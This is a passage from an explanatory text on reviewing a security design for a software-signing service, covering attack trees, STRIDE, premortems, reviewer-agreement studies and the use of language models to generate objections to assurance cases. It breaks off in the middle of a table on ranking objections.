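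The tree is most useful for testing a proposed mitigation. Suppose the replacement desk starts phoning the manager named on the request and waits a day before issuing the key, which raises the cost of that route from $500 to $9,000. The attack now costs only $2,000, because the attacker will take a colleague's key instead. Suppose the company also puts a PIN on each key, and learning a PIN costs $3,000. Taking a key then becomes an AND node that costs $5,000, which is the new cost of the attack. Stronger encryption on the backup would not raise that cost, because a much cheaper route would remain.

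All these figures are guesses, and they depend on the attacker. An outsider who has stolen one manager's password must still get past that manager's hardware key, so every route that needs a manager's approval costs the outsider more. A manager who fears prison may prefer an expensive route that nobody will notice to a cheap one that leaves a witness. Adding the costs of separate steps can also overstate the total if the steps share work, since an attacker who needs the same administrator's password twice only has to obtain it once.

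If the individual costs in an incomplete tree are right, the figure at the root is the most that the cheapest attack could cost, because adding a branch that the reviewers missed can lower the figure but not raise it. A company that treats a root figure of $5,000 as the price of breaking its design is therefore assuming that nobody will find a cheaper attack.

There is some evidence that attack trees help people think of more attacks. In an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre, 63 students seemed to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, in which people start from the system's normal functions and consider how somebody might abuse them. But Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen point out in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that the experimenters did not assess whether the threats were correct.

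### Going through a checklist

Reviewers can guard against forgotten branches by using a list that somebody else compiled. The best-known example is STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six categories of threat.

| Category | What the attacker does | A threat to the signing service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | A manager approves with a colleague's key |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | A developer swaps the file between the two approvals |
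| Repudiation | Denies having done something | A manager says that somebody else used the key |
| Information disclosure | Obtains secret information | An employee copies the backup of the signing key |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | An outsider floods the server when an urgent fix is due |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights reserved for others | A developer obtains an administrator's rights |

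The team first draws a diagram of the people and outside systems, the programs that process data, the places that store it and the flows between them. It then matches each element to the threat categories that apply. For example, a person outside the system may be impersonated or may deny an action, whereas a program is exposed to all six categories. For each match, the team looks up more specific threats in a catalogue, discards those its assumptions rule out, and documents the rest.

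The checklist is not based on what the designers promised, so the reviewers still have to compare each threat with the signing service's top claim. A flood of traffic could delay an urgent fix, and a manager's denial could ruin an investigation, but neither would make that claim false.

The assumptions also deserve scrutiny. Van Landuyt and Joosen's *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (2021) examined 640 assumptions in 96 threat models of the same system and found that people mostly used them to exclude threats from further analysis. This saves effort when the assumption is true, but a team that wrongly assumes developers' laptops are secure will dismiss a real threat without examining it.

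### How much people find with STRIDE

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well the method works when beginners use it. Over three years, they asked 57 master's students in computer science to analyse a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years, ten teams of three to five students worked from about 50 pages of documentation, and each team spent an average of 25 person-hours. Two security experts marked the results.

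On average, a team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Precision (the share of reported threats that were correct) averaged 0.81, and recall (the share of existing threats that the team reported) averaged 0.36. Teams found about 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 if the time spent writing them up is included.

The low recall is striking because the students had been told to use Microsoft's catalogue, which contained every threat they were counted as missing. The experts counted a threat as missed only if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system and did not appear in the team's report. The researchers suspected that the catalogue's length overwhelmed the students, since the section on denial of service alone led to 20 specific threats. The experts' count excluded missed threats that were not in the catalogue, so the teams' recall of everything that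 could go wrong was probably even lower.

The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, though it also reported 15 incorrect ones, more than any other team. The worst found 8 and missed 52. The time a team spent had no measurable relationship to the number of correct threats it found. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more. Most students did not realise how much they had missed, which is worrying because in ordinary work no expert counts the missed threats afterwards.

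In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with controls on who could log in and what they could do. Precision fell slightly to 0.76 and recall to 0.31. The teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they assumed that users would log in somehow, although the assignment had asked them to deal with this. Afterwards, they called for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the system for longer, but the result suggests that a checklist can be useful even if people use it badly.

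Later results showed lower precision. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students, nearly all in pairs, had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system. Average precision was 0.40 for pairs that examined each element of the diagram and 0.43 for pairs that examined each interaction between elements. The original 2018 experiment, which had larger teams and more time, reported 0.62 and 0.58. One pair in the replication reported 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones. Part of this is due to strict marking, since a threat without a description or a stated assumption counted as incorrect even if the student had identified a real problem. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall.

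All these participants were students, and professionals may do better. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared assessing risk at the start of the analysis with assessing it at the end, in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed the feasibility of each attack in more detail. Those who considered it last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The study found no difference in the two groups' productivity in discovering high-priority threats, so the first group may have found more partly because they worked longer.

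### Assuming that the design has already failed

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A leader tells the team to imagine that its plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. Klein thought this would help people who had kept quiet about their doubts to speak up, because it is harder to call anyone disloyal when everyone has been asked to explain a failure.

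For the signing service, the leader might say that a year has passed and a malicious update with two valid approvals has reached a million computers. One manager writes that forty updates were waiting on a Friday evening and both approvers clicked through them without reading. Two people did approve the update, so the top claim is still true. A reviewer who only attacks the stated claim could easily miss that the company may have promised the wrong thing.

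The experimental evidence for the method is weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein wrote that "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that an event has already happened, makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He was citing *Back to the Future* (1989) by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who asked people to explain hypothetical events. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was presented as certain. Whether it lay in the past or the future mattered much less. Because the events were hypothetical, nobody could check whether the reasons were correct. The experiments support the idea that certainty leads people to offer more reasons, which is useful for generating objections, but they don't show that the objections are better.

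Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another approach, such as listing arguments for and against. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is good if the plan is bad, but a premortem might reduce confidence in a good plan too. A better test would use designs with known flaws and count how many each group found.

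### Counting the errors that reviewers miss

Editors of medical journals have tested peer reviewers by inserting known errors into a paper, sending it out for review and counting how many of the errors the reviewers reported.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the paper's authorship from reviewers nor asking them to sign their reports made a real difference to this number.

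In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues repeated the exercise with 607 of the journal's reviewers and three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of these errors in the first paper. Some reviewers then received training, either in a workshop or through materials to study at home. The average across all groups was 2.71 for the second paper and 3.0 for the third, and the training had only a small effect.

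These reviewers therefore found between a quarter and a third of the errors, close to the recall of the students using STRIDE. The comparison is loose because journal reviewers work alone, usually for a few hours, and have little reason to keep looking after finding a fatal mistake. A red team with several weeks should do better. But both sets of results suggest that a single competent reader will miss most of a document's flaws.

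Adding reviewers helps, but some errors are hard for everybody. If five reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, roughly the average for the first paper, together they would find 1 − 0.71⁵, or about 82% of the errors. They would find fewer in practice because they tend to catch and miss the same ones. Many of Schroter's reviewers noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, and another reviewer would probably have noticed it too. It makes more sense to add a reviewer with a different background or method than another of the same kind.

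An organisation can also test its reviewers by planting errors in its own designs. Before a review of the signing service, the engineers could add three flaws to the reviewers' copy of the plan, such as an administrator who can switch off the log. If the reviewers find only one, the company should hesitate to assume that the parts they didn't criticise are sound. The planted flaws need to resemble real ones, and somebody has to make sure they never get into the product.

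### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Members of a red team may think the design they are attacking is excellent. Psychologists have studied a similar situation, in which a group appoints a devil's advocate to argue against the decision it is about to make.

Appointing a critic seems to help. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when they received an expert's plan with a critique of it than when they received the plan alone.

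A critic who sincerely disagrees may be more useful than one told to disagree. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups with each kind of critic and found that sincere dissent led the other members to think of more and better solutions. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate tested did as well, not even one whom the group knew to believe the assigned position. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001) found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

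These findings may not apply to technical reviews, because the groups in the experiments were discussing matters of judgement and the researchers measured what people thought or decided afterwards. Whether one person acting alone can get an update signed is a question of fact. If a red team member demonstrates the attack, it doesn't matter whether that person doubted the design beforehand, and the engineers can hardly dismiss the result as role-playing.

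The experiments are more relevant to objections that nobody can demonstrate, such as a warning that managers will stop reading the updates they approve. Engineers who hear a dozen such warnings from a standing red team at every review may come to treat them as a formality. The company could reduce this risk by inviting people who opposed the design during its discussion to join the review. It could also ask red team members which of their objections they believe. That would take almost no effort and would help the engineers distinguish sincere objections from those raised only to fill an assigned role.

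### Objections written by AI

Language models can produce objections in seconds, and safety engineers have tried using them to find defeaters. In an early experiment, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on claims from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. The model received one claim at a time, with no other information about the system. Human analysts had already recorded 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched over a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

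Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, tested a more practical arrangement. In eliminative argumentation, engineers write their doubts into the assurance case and become more confident as they remove them. The researchers had a model propose more doubts, each supposed to state what was wrong, where, and why it mattered. The model proposed 171 doubts about two industrial cases, one for the CERN system and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. The cases' developers confirmed that 25% of these were reasonable or identified errors in the argument.

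Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reproduce two of the objections. One is that the cruise control depends on a radar and machine-learning system whose inner workings nobody has analysed, so engineers may not be able to predict its failures. The other is that the CERN argument relies on a single system to detect when the beam is losing particles.

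Viger (2025), in a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reported that about 52% of the 171 objections had concrete information about what, where and why, and about 5% were unusable because they were irrelevant or incoherent. However, reviewers often disagreed about the quality of individual objections. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of the objections it generated. About 23% of the objections in that study came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model.

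With eight participants, those percentages could easily change in a larger study. Adoption is also a crude measure of quality, since an engineer might reject a correct objection that the case already answers, or accept a trivial one because it is easy to deal with. But each side found things the other missed, which is a good reason to use both. The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after their own first pass. That order seems sensible, because people who see the model's list first may stop looking at the end of it.

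Viger argues that a model's false objections are relatively harmless because they create unnecessary doubt instead of unjustified confidence. This is true of one that an engineer examines and rejects, but less true of a hundred, which leave the engineer less time for real objections. The long record of defeated objections may also make the finished case look impressive. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of superficial and "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that engineers record the reasons for including or dismissing each one.

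### Are these objections ordinary hazards under another name?

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, are sceptical of the whole approach. The two NASA researchers surveyed 14 works on using language models with assurance cases, six of which proposed generating defeaters. They noticed that some published defeaters are just failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which safety engineers already have systematic ways to find. They ask whether searching for defeaters adds to those methods or replaces them, and whether it is as effective and as cheap as whatever it replaces.

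*CoDefeater* partly supports their suspicion. The model suggested five plausible objections that the drone's analysts had overlooked: a faulty component that drains the battery, an emergency that prolongs the flight, a missed waypoint, a long struggle to recover a GPS signal, and interference that the drone must keep dodging, such as attacks by birds. All five are possible events that a thorough hazard analysis could have listed. The model did worst at questioning the assumptions in a claim. One claim was that the CERN system would respond to the loss of a particular 10 MHz signal. A human analyst had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model never did.

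A forgotten hazard is worth finding whatever we call it, and bird attacks do endanger drones. But if a model supplies only hazards, a company cannot conclude from a long list of answered defeaters that anyone has tested the reasoning. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by giving the model a case and its completed hazard analysis, then counting only the objections missing from the analysis.

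Graydon and Lehman also question how the experiments were scored. The CERN case was public before the model's training ended, so the model may have been repeating defeaters it had already read. This makes the number of matches hard to interpret, though it is less of a problem for the new objections about the drone. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with cheaper alternatives, such as giving people a checklist of common defeaters. The STRIDE results give reason to doubt that a checklist would be enough, but also reason to try combining a checklist with a model, since a model can work through 20 kinds of denial of service without fatigue.

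### Results with newer models

Experiments published since then test more capable models but provide less evidence of how many real weaknesses the models find. In *LLMs as Judges*, from November 2025, researchers turned established criteria for reviewing assurance cases into formal rules and used them to instruct four models. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. Most of the models reviewed the cases fairly well, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help a developer. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which doesn't measure how many known flaws each model found.

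*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests models on the narrower task of classifying known threats. It uses six threats to 5G mobile networks, which together cover all the STRIDE categories. A model could classify all six correctly without being able to find any threats in a new design.

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that experts had been reviewing for two years. The attack is among the results that are hard to reconcile with Graydon and Lehman's 2025 account, which described language models as reproducing patterns from their training data without grasping the principles behind them and warned that they would struggle with unusual cases. But we cannot tell from one success how many false objections a reviewer would have to read to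 find a good one.

A company can measure this on its own work. It could ask the model to review the original documents for designs that it finished after the model's training ended and has since found flaws in. The engineers would then count the known flaws the model found, the false objections it raised and the hours they spent telling real flaws from false objections. They should also give the documents to a few people who have never seen them, because what matters is how much the model adds to what those people find.

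## How to tell a substantive objection from a weak one

A red team with a checklist, an attack tree and a language model can produce a hundred objections to one design. Some identify fatal flaws, while others are false, or true but harmless. The engineers don't have time to investigate them all fully, so they first need to work out which ones are substantive, meaning they would matter if true. This often takes minutes, whereas checking whether an objection is true may take days.

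### Attacking the claim, the evidence or the reasoning

A defeater can attack a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished objections to a conclusion from objections to the inference behind it, and Henry Prakken drew attention to objections to the premises. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) applies all three kinds of objection to assurance cases.

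Three kinds of defeater can apply to the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as Harry having renounced his citizenship. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is false, such as Harry having been born in London. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, his birth there did not make him British. He may have become British later by living in the United Kingdom, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think he is British.

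One claim about the signing service was that nobody can use the signing key outside the server. The evidence was a certificate for the chip that stores the key.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | An objection to the signing service |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | An engineer keeps a working copy of the key on a laptop |
| Undermining | The evidence | The certificate is for an older model of the chip |
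| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The certificate shows that the chip never releases a key, but the engineers created this key elsewhere and then loaded it into the chip |

Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because every statement in the case may be true. In a software testing example from Goodenough and colleagues, engineers conclude that a program has no glaring errors because they found none in any of its blocks of code. If their list of blocks is incomplete, the program may still have a glaring error in a missing block, even if they were right about every block on the list.

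All three kinds can be substantive, but they require different responses. If a rebutting defeater is true, the engineers have to change the design or the claim. If one of the other kinds is true, the claim may still be correct, and better evidence may be enough. Goodenough and colleagues consider this difference irrelevant to confidence, since any defeater that nobody has eliminated is a reason for doubt. That is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to trust the design today, but the engineers need to know whether to change something or gather better evidence.

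The terms vary a little between authors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses only Pollock's two kinds, and suggests answering rebutting defeaters by adding subclaims that deny them. For the signing service, the engineers might add "No copy of the key exists outside the chip", which would then need supporting evidence.

### Five questions to ask

Reviewers can test an objection for substance by asking five questions in order:

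1. Does it say what fails, where and why?
2. If it were true, would a claim that the design needs become false or lose its support?
3. Is it inside the threat model or, if not, does it show that the threat model is wrong?
4. What observation would settle it?
5. Does it count equally against every alternative, including doing nothing?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because nobody can answer the later ones about an objection that doesn't specify what fails. *Defeater Cards* criticizes several defeaters in the literature for amounting to "Unless it doesn't work". Engineers can't refute such an objection because they don't know what they would have to show. The paper also cites the computer scientist John Rushby's argument that nobody can falsify a challenge that has no defined scope.

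To answer the question about claims, reviewers assume for the moment that the objection is true, which spares them a long argument over facts that may not matter. They should also consider claims that the design depends on but nobody wrote down. For example, the signing service depends on customers' computers checking signatures properly, but no row of the assurance case mentions this.

Engineers may leave an attacker out of the threat model because they considered the danger and accepted it, or because they never thought of it. So reviewers shouldn't dismiss an objection just because it involves an attacker outside the threat model. They should ask whether someone relying on the design's top claim would expect protection from that attacker. If so, the threat model is too narrow to support the claim.

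Naming the observation that would settle an objection stops both sides from changing the standard once the result is in. It also separates facts from matters of opinion. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort reviewers' comments on scientific papers by what would settle them: the paper itself, other literature, the world or nothing. A reader can check whether a paper's experiments omit a particular comparison, but two competent readers may never agree on whether its techniques "look incremental". An objection that nobody can settle may still be correct, but the company will have to treat it as a judgement about risk.

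An objection that applies equally to every option may well be true, and may even make the top claim false as written, but it gives the company no reason to choose a different design. If one system has the problem much worse than the others, though, "every system has that problem" is a poor reply.

### Six objections to the signing service

Suppose the company adds a rule to its plan that lets a manager who goes on holiday name a colleague as a stand-in. If the company does nothing, one engineer will keep signing every update on a laptop. The reviewers submit six objections.

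| Objection | What the questions reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone who copied the server's database would have all ten managers' passwords." | Nobody can approve a file without a hardware key, so no claim falls | Not substantive |
| "Who approves updates when a manager is on holiday?" | A stand-in can approve the same file under two names | Substantive and true |
| "An administrator could install software that always reports two approvals." | The threat model omits administrators, but the top claim says "no one person" | Substantive, and the threat model is wrong |
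| "One manager could approve from the office and again from home." | The top claim would fall, but the server counts keys and not logins | Substantive but false |
| "The chip's manufacturer may have built in a back door." | The laptop's manufacturer may have done the same | No reason to prefer the laptop |
| "The test server worries me." | It doesn't say what fails | The reviewer needs to find out more |

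The objection about passwords is weak, though it sounds the most alarming because the attacker gets all of them at once. Without a hardware key, an outsider with ten passwords can log in as anybody but can't approve anything. The company should still protect its passwords, and the reviewers should check that the desk that issues replacement keys doesn't accept a password as proof of identity. If it does, the objection becomes substantive.

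The question about holidays sounds administrative, but it is a substantive objection because it leads to a case where the top claim is false. Suppose Bob goes away and names Alice as his stand-in, so the server lets her approve updates on his behalf as well as her own. She uploads a malicious file and approves it once as herself and once for Bob, and the server records the approval of two managers. She has used an ordinary feature of the design, without stealing a key or breaking any software.

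The company can answer the objection about administrators by adding them to the threat model and protecting the server against them. It could instead weaken the top claim to "No one release manager can get an update signed alone". That would be honest, but customers might reasonably ask who else can get an update signed alone.

An objection can be substantive even if it is false. The objection about approving from home would be fatal to the design if it were true, so the reviewer was right to raise it, but somebody can refute it in five minutes by trying to approve the same file twice with one key.

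A hidden back door in the chip is much harder to rule out, and the company probably can't do so. It should record the possibility as a residual risk and choose between the designs it has. But if an engineer proposes a server with two chips from different manufacturers, both of which must take part in every signature, the objection no longer counts equally against every design, and the reviewers will have to reconsider it.

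### Vague doubts and theoretical weaknesses

It would be a mistake for reviewers to apply the questions so strictly that they throw away an objection like "The test server worries me". An experienced engineer may notice that something resembles an old failure before being able to say what is wrong, and a busy team is most likely to ignore a doubt that its author can't defend.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest that decision-makers record any unease about a case and use it to start a directed search. The searcher might ask whether the case leaves out awkward facts, or whether it holds together only because somebody drew the system's boundary too tightly. A doubt that survives the search becomes a defeater, and the decision-maker also records any doubt that the search resolves.

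In the signing example, the worried reviewer turns a vague doubt into a precise, fatal objection by spending an hour finding out what the test server is for. The engineers loaded the real signing key into it and set it to require one approval, so that tests would run faster. Any manager can therefore use the server to sign an update that customers' computers will accept.

Barrett and colleagues tried this provisional method on two scenarios and have not shown that it finds more flaws than an ordinary review. It also takes time, and a team can't spend an hour on every uneasy feeling, so a short, fixed time limit for each one seems a sensible compromise.

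The opposite mistake is to dismiss a precise objection as "only theoretical" because nobody has exploited the weakness. This reply is worthless for a design that nobody has built, since no attack could have happened yet.

Even for a system in use, a year without any sign of trouble is weak evidence that an alleged weakness isn't real. Suppose that attackers would have a 50% chance of exploiting a real weakness within a year, and that the company would notice one such attack in five. If the weakness is real, the chance of a year without any sign of trouble is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.9. If it isn't real, the chance is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. With other figures, the ratio will still be close to 1 whenever attackers are good at hiding.

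An objection can be substantive even if the attack it describes is difficult. Reviewers can reasonably investigate difficult attacks after easy ones, and severity scores usually take difficulty into account. But attacks tend to get easier over time, and a design may stay in use for decades. Dual EC, a random-number generator, remained in a US standard for years after cryptographers showed how it could hide a back door.

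### How often two experts agree

The five questions still leave room for judgement, so two reviewers may sort the same objections differently. Rohlinger and colleagues measured how often this happened with objections GPT-4 wrote about a car's cruise control and the protection system at CERN. Two reviewers scored each part of an objection (what was wrong, where and why). They gave a part 0 if it was missing or did not follow the instructions, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

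Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything less. The results were poor.

| Part of the objection | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The lowest figure is easy to work out by hand. The two reviewers gave the same "why" score to 42 of the 75 objections to the cruise control. One reviewer gave one 0, nineteen 1s and fifty-five 2s, and the other gave one 0, twenty-four 1s and fifty 2s.

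If they had scored at random in those proportions, they would both have given a 2 to about 55 × 50 / 75 = 36.67 objections, a 1 to 19 × 24 / 75 = 6.08, and a 0 to 1 × 1 / 75 = 0.01. Chance alone would therefore produce about 42.76 agreements. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (42 − 42.76) / (75 − 42.76) = −0.76 / 32.24 = −0.024

Kappa is this low partly because the scores were lopsided. Both reviewers gave a 2 most of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. If each had given every score 25 times, we would expect only 25 agreements by chance, and the same 42 agreements would have given a kappa of (42 − 25) / (75 − 25), or 0.34.

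Correlations between reviewers' scores can fall for a similar reason. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the correlation between two reviewers' initial scores for the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.22 in 2025, and to 0.19 for the 2027 conference. Up to 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but the papers' ratings had moved closer together, so an ordinary difference of opinion affected their ranking more.

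The safety reviewers disagreed about 33 of the 75 objections, so lopsided scores don't fully explain their low agreement. At least 31 of these disagreements were between a 1 and a 2, since each reviewer gave only one 0. So they mostly agreed that the model had offered a reason, but disagreed about whether it was specific enough. They agreed most about "where", which suggests that it is easier to judge whether an objection points to a particular place than whether its reasoning is good. The scores don't measure how well experts agree about whether an objection is true, because nobody asked the reviewers to judge that.

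Rohlinger and colleagues tried to replace this variable judgement with software. They trained it mainly on objections the reviewers agreed on, tested it on disputed ones, and reported that agreement improved by roughly 40%. But the software gave 40 of the 42 disputed objections to the cruise control the top score for "why", which is consistent but doesn't help anyone tell a strong objection from a weak one.

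### Two committees, the same papers

The largest tests of whether separate groups of experts reach the same verdict come from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.33.

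The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 203 of the papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

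The 23% figure slightly understates disagreement. It counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. *The Review Lottery* (2026) excludes those papers, which raises the disagreement to 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how harshly each reviewer marked, came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. After the 2021 experiment, the organisers asked senior reviewers about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of replies, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%.

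Some of the disagreements were about facts, though, as when one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered their flaws fatal. In two more cases, both committees knew about a flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts, so agreement within a red team doesn't guarantee that it is right.

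Reviewers of a security design have an easier task than conference reviewers in one respect, because they compare the design with a written claim. Conference reviewers also judge whether a paper is original and important, and have to choose about a quarter of the submissions. Reviewers of the signing service would probably agree more often than conference reviewers about whether a stand-in can approve a file twice, but they might not agree more often about whether managers will read what they approve.

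### Agreement and correctness

Whether several people raised an objection independently is a poor test of whether it is substantive, because reviewers of the same work often raise different points. Liu and colleagues measured this overlap on 298 papers from the 2021 experiment, using a language model to split the reviews into separate comments and match them across the committees. Only 34% of the reviewers' comments had a counterpart from the other committee, even when the same point made at a different level of detail counted as a match. 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer.

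For 101 of the papers, a model also checked the comments against the paper. To refute a comment, the model had to quote a passage that contradicted it. In a test with known answers, the model got 48 of 50 right. Of the comments that could be settled from the paper, it refuted 18%, upheld 34% and left the rest undecided. Comments made by both committees were no more likely to be right than comments made by only one.

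The 18% may be too high as an estimate of reviewers' mistakes. The model read the final versions of the papers, and 89% of the comments it refuted were claims that something was missing. The authors may have added some of that material because the reviewer asked for it. But the model may have missed other reviewer mistakes, since it refuted a comment only when it found a clear contradiction.

Each committee also had an area chair, who read the reviews and wrote a note explaining the decision. The chairs do not seem to have filtered out mistaken objections. Among the comments on which the model reached a clear verdict, it refuted 34% of those from chairs, the same share as for reviewers. People who triage objections need to check them against the design, not just pass on the ones that sound convincing.

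Discussion can create agreement without improving the decision. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after the authors replied and the reviewers conferred. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without giving the simulated reviewers new information, agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can correct misunderstandings, which the simulation leaves out. But at NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after discussion.

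A red team should have its members write down their verdicts before discussing them. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistent reviewers can be consistently wrong. For example, two committees that both chose papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly.

### Making judgements more consistent

Giving reviewers the same things to check can reduce the differences between them. Liu and colleagues extracted a checklist of 100 items from past reviews and had a model fill it in for each paper. In a small study, 20 people ranked sets of three papers with and without the completed checklist. They ordered 48% of pairs differently from the NeurIPS ranking without it and 22% with it, which shows closer agreement with earlier reviewers. Liu and colleagues recognise that a shared list could lead everyone to overlook whatever it leaves out.

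*Defeater Cards* standardises how people write down an objection, which it calls a defeater. It reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria, in five groups, for documenting a defeater well.

| Group | What the card should record |
|---|---|
| Origin | How somebody found the defeater; what event revealed it; which version of the system and stage of its life it concerns |
| People | The contributors' expertise; a record of what each contributed or challenged |
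| Reasons and scope | Why somebody included, ranked or dismissed it; its assumptions; its severity and likelihood; the conditions in which it applies; the component it affects |
| Response | The mitigation and its limits; monitoring and reasons to look again; the residual risk; how reliable the mitigation is |
| Debate | The challenges and replies; the decisions made in each round of review |

The card arranges this information under what, why, who, when, where and how. In one example, the claim is that a drone reliably detects nearby aircraft. The drone combines signals from several sensors, and its safety argument rests on the assumption that this makes detection more reliable. The "why" entry is that badly calibrated sensors can make the combined result worse. This is an undercutting defeater, which a reader could easily miss in a shorter note such as "The sensors may disagree".

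The format also helps a reader find gaps. The same card lists glare, cloud and radar clutter among the causes of the problem, but its mitigation is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That may help with glare but not with radar clutter. The card does list the failure of several sensors as a remaining risk.

Some of the criteria match the questions about substance. A reader can learn what fails, where and why from a card with a clear scope, a named component and an explicit reason. But none of the 16 directly covers what observation would settle the objection, or whether the objection applies equally to the alternatives. A company that adopts the cards could easily add criteria for both.

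The researchers filled in the cards themselves, for two detailed case studies and twelve other examples. They report no study of other people using the cards, and did not measure whether reviewers who use them agree more often or make fewer mistakes. Filling in a card takes time, which matters to a team with a hundred objections. The researchers also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people carefully document minor objections and leave out the ones that threaten the design.

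## Which objections to examine first when there are many

Reviewers may have more objections than they can investigate, even after discarding those that wouldn't matter if true. They then have to decide which to check first and which to skip.

### Weighing the loss against the cost of checking

An objection is worth examining when p × L > c, where p is the probability that it is right, L is the loss the company would avoid by learning about the problem now if it is right, and c is the cost of checking it. A flaw that somebody will notice and cheaply correct next month therefore has a small L.

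Suppose the company with the signing service also claims that its log shows who approved each update. Here are three objections, with invented figures.

| Objection | Probability | Loss | p × L | Cost of checking | p × L per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider could work out the signing key, because the chip's random numbers are predictable | 1% | $50,000,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | 25 |
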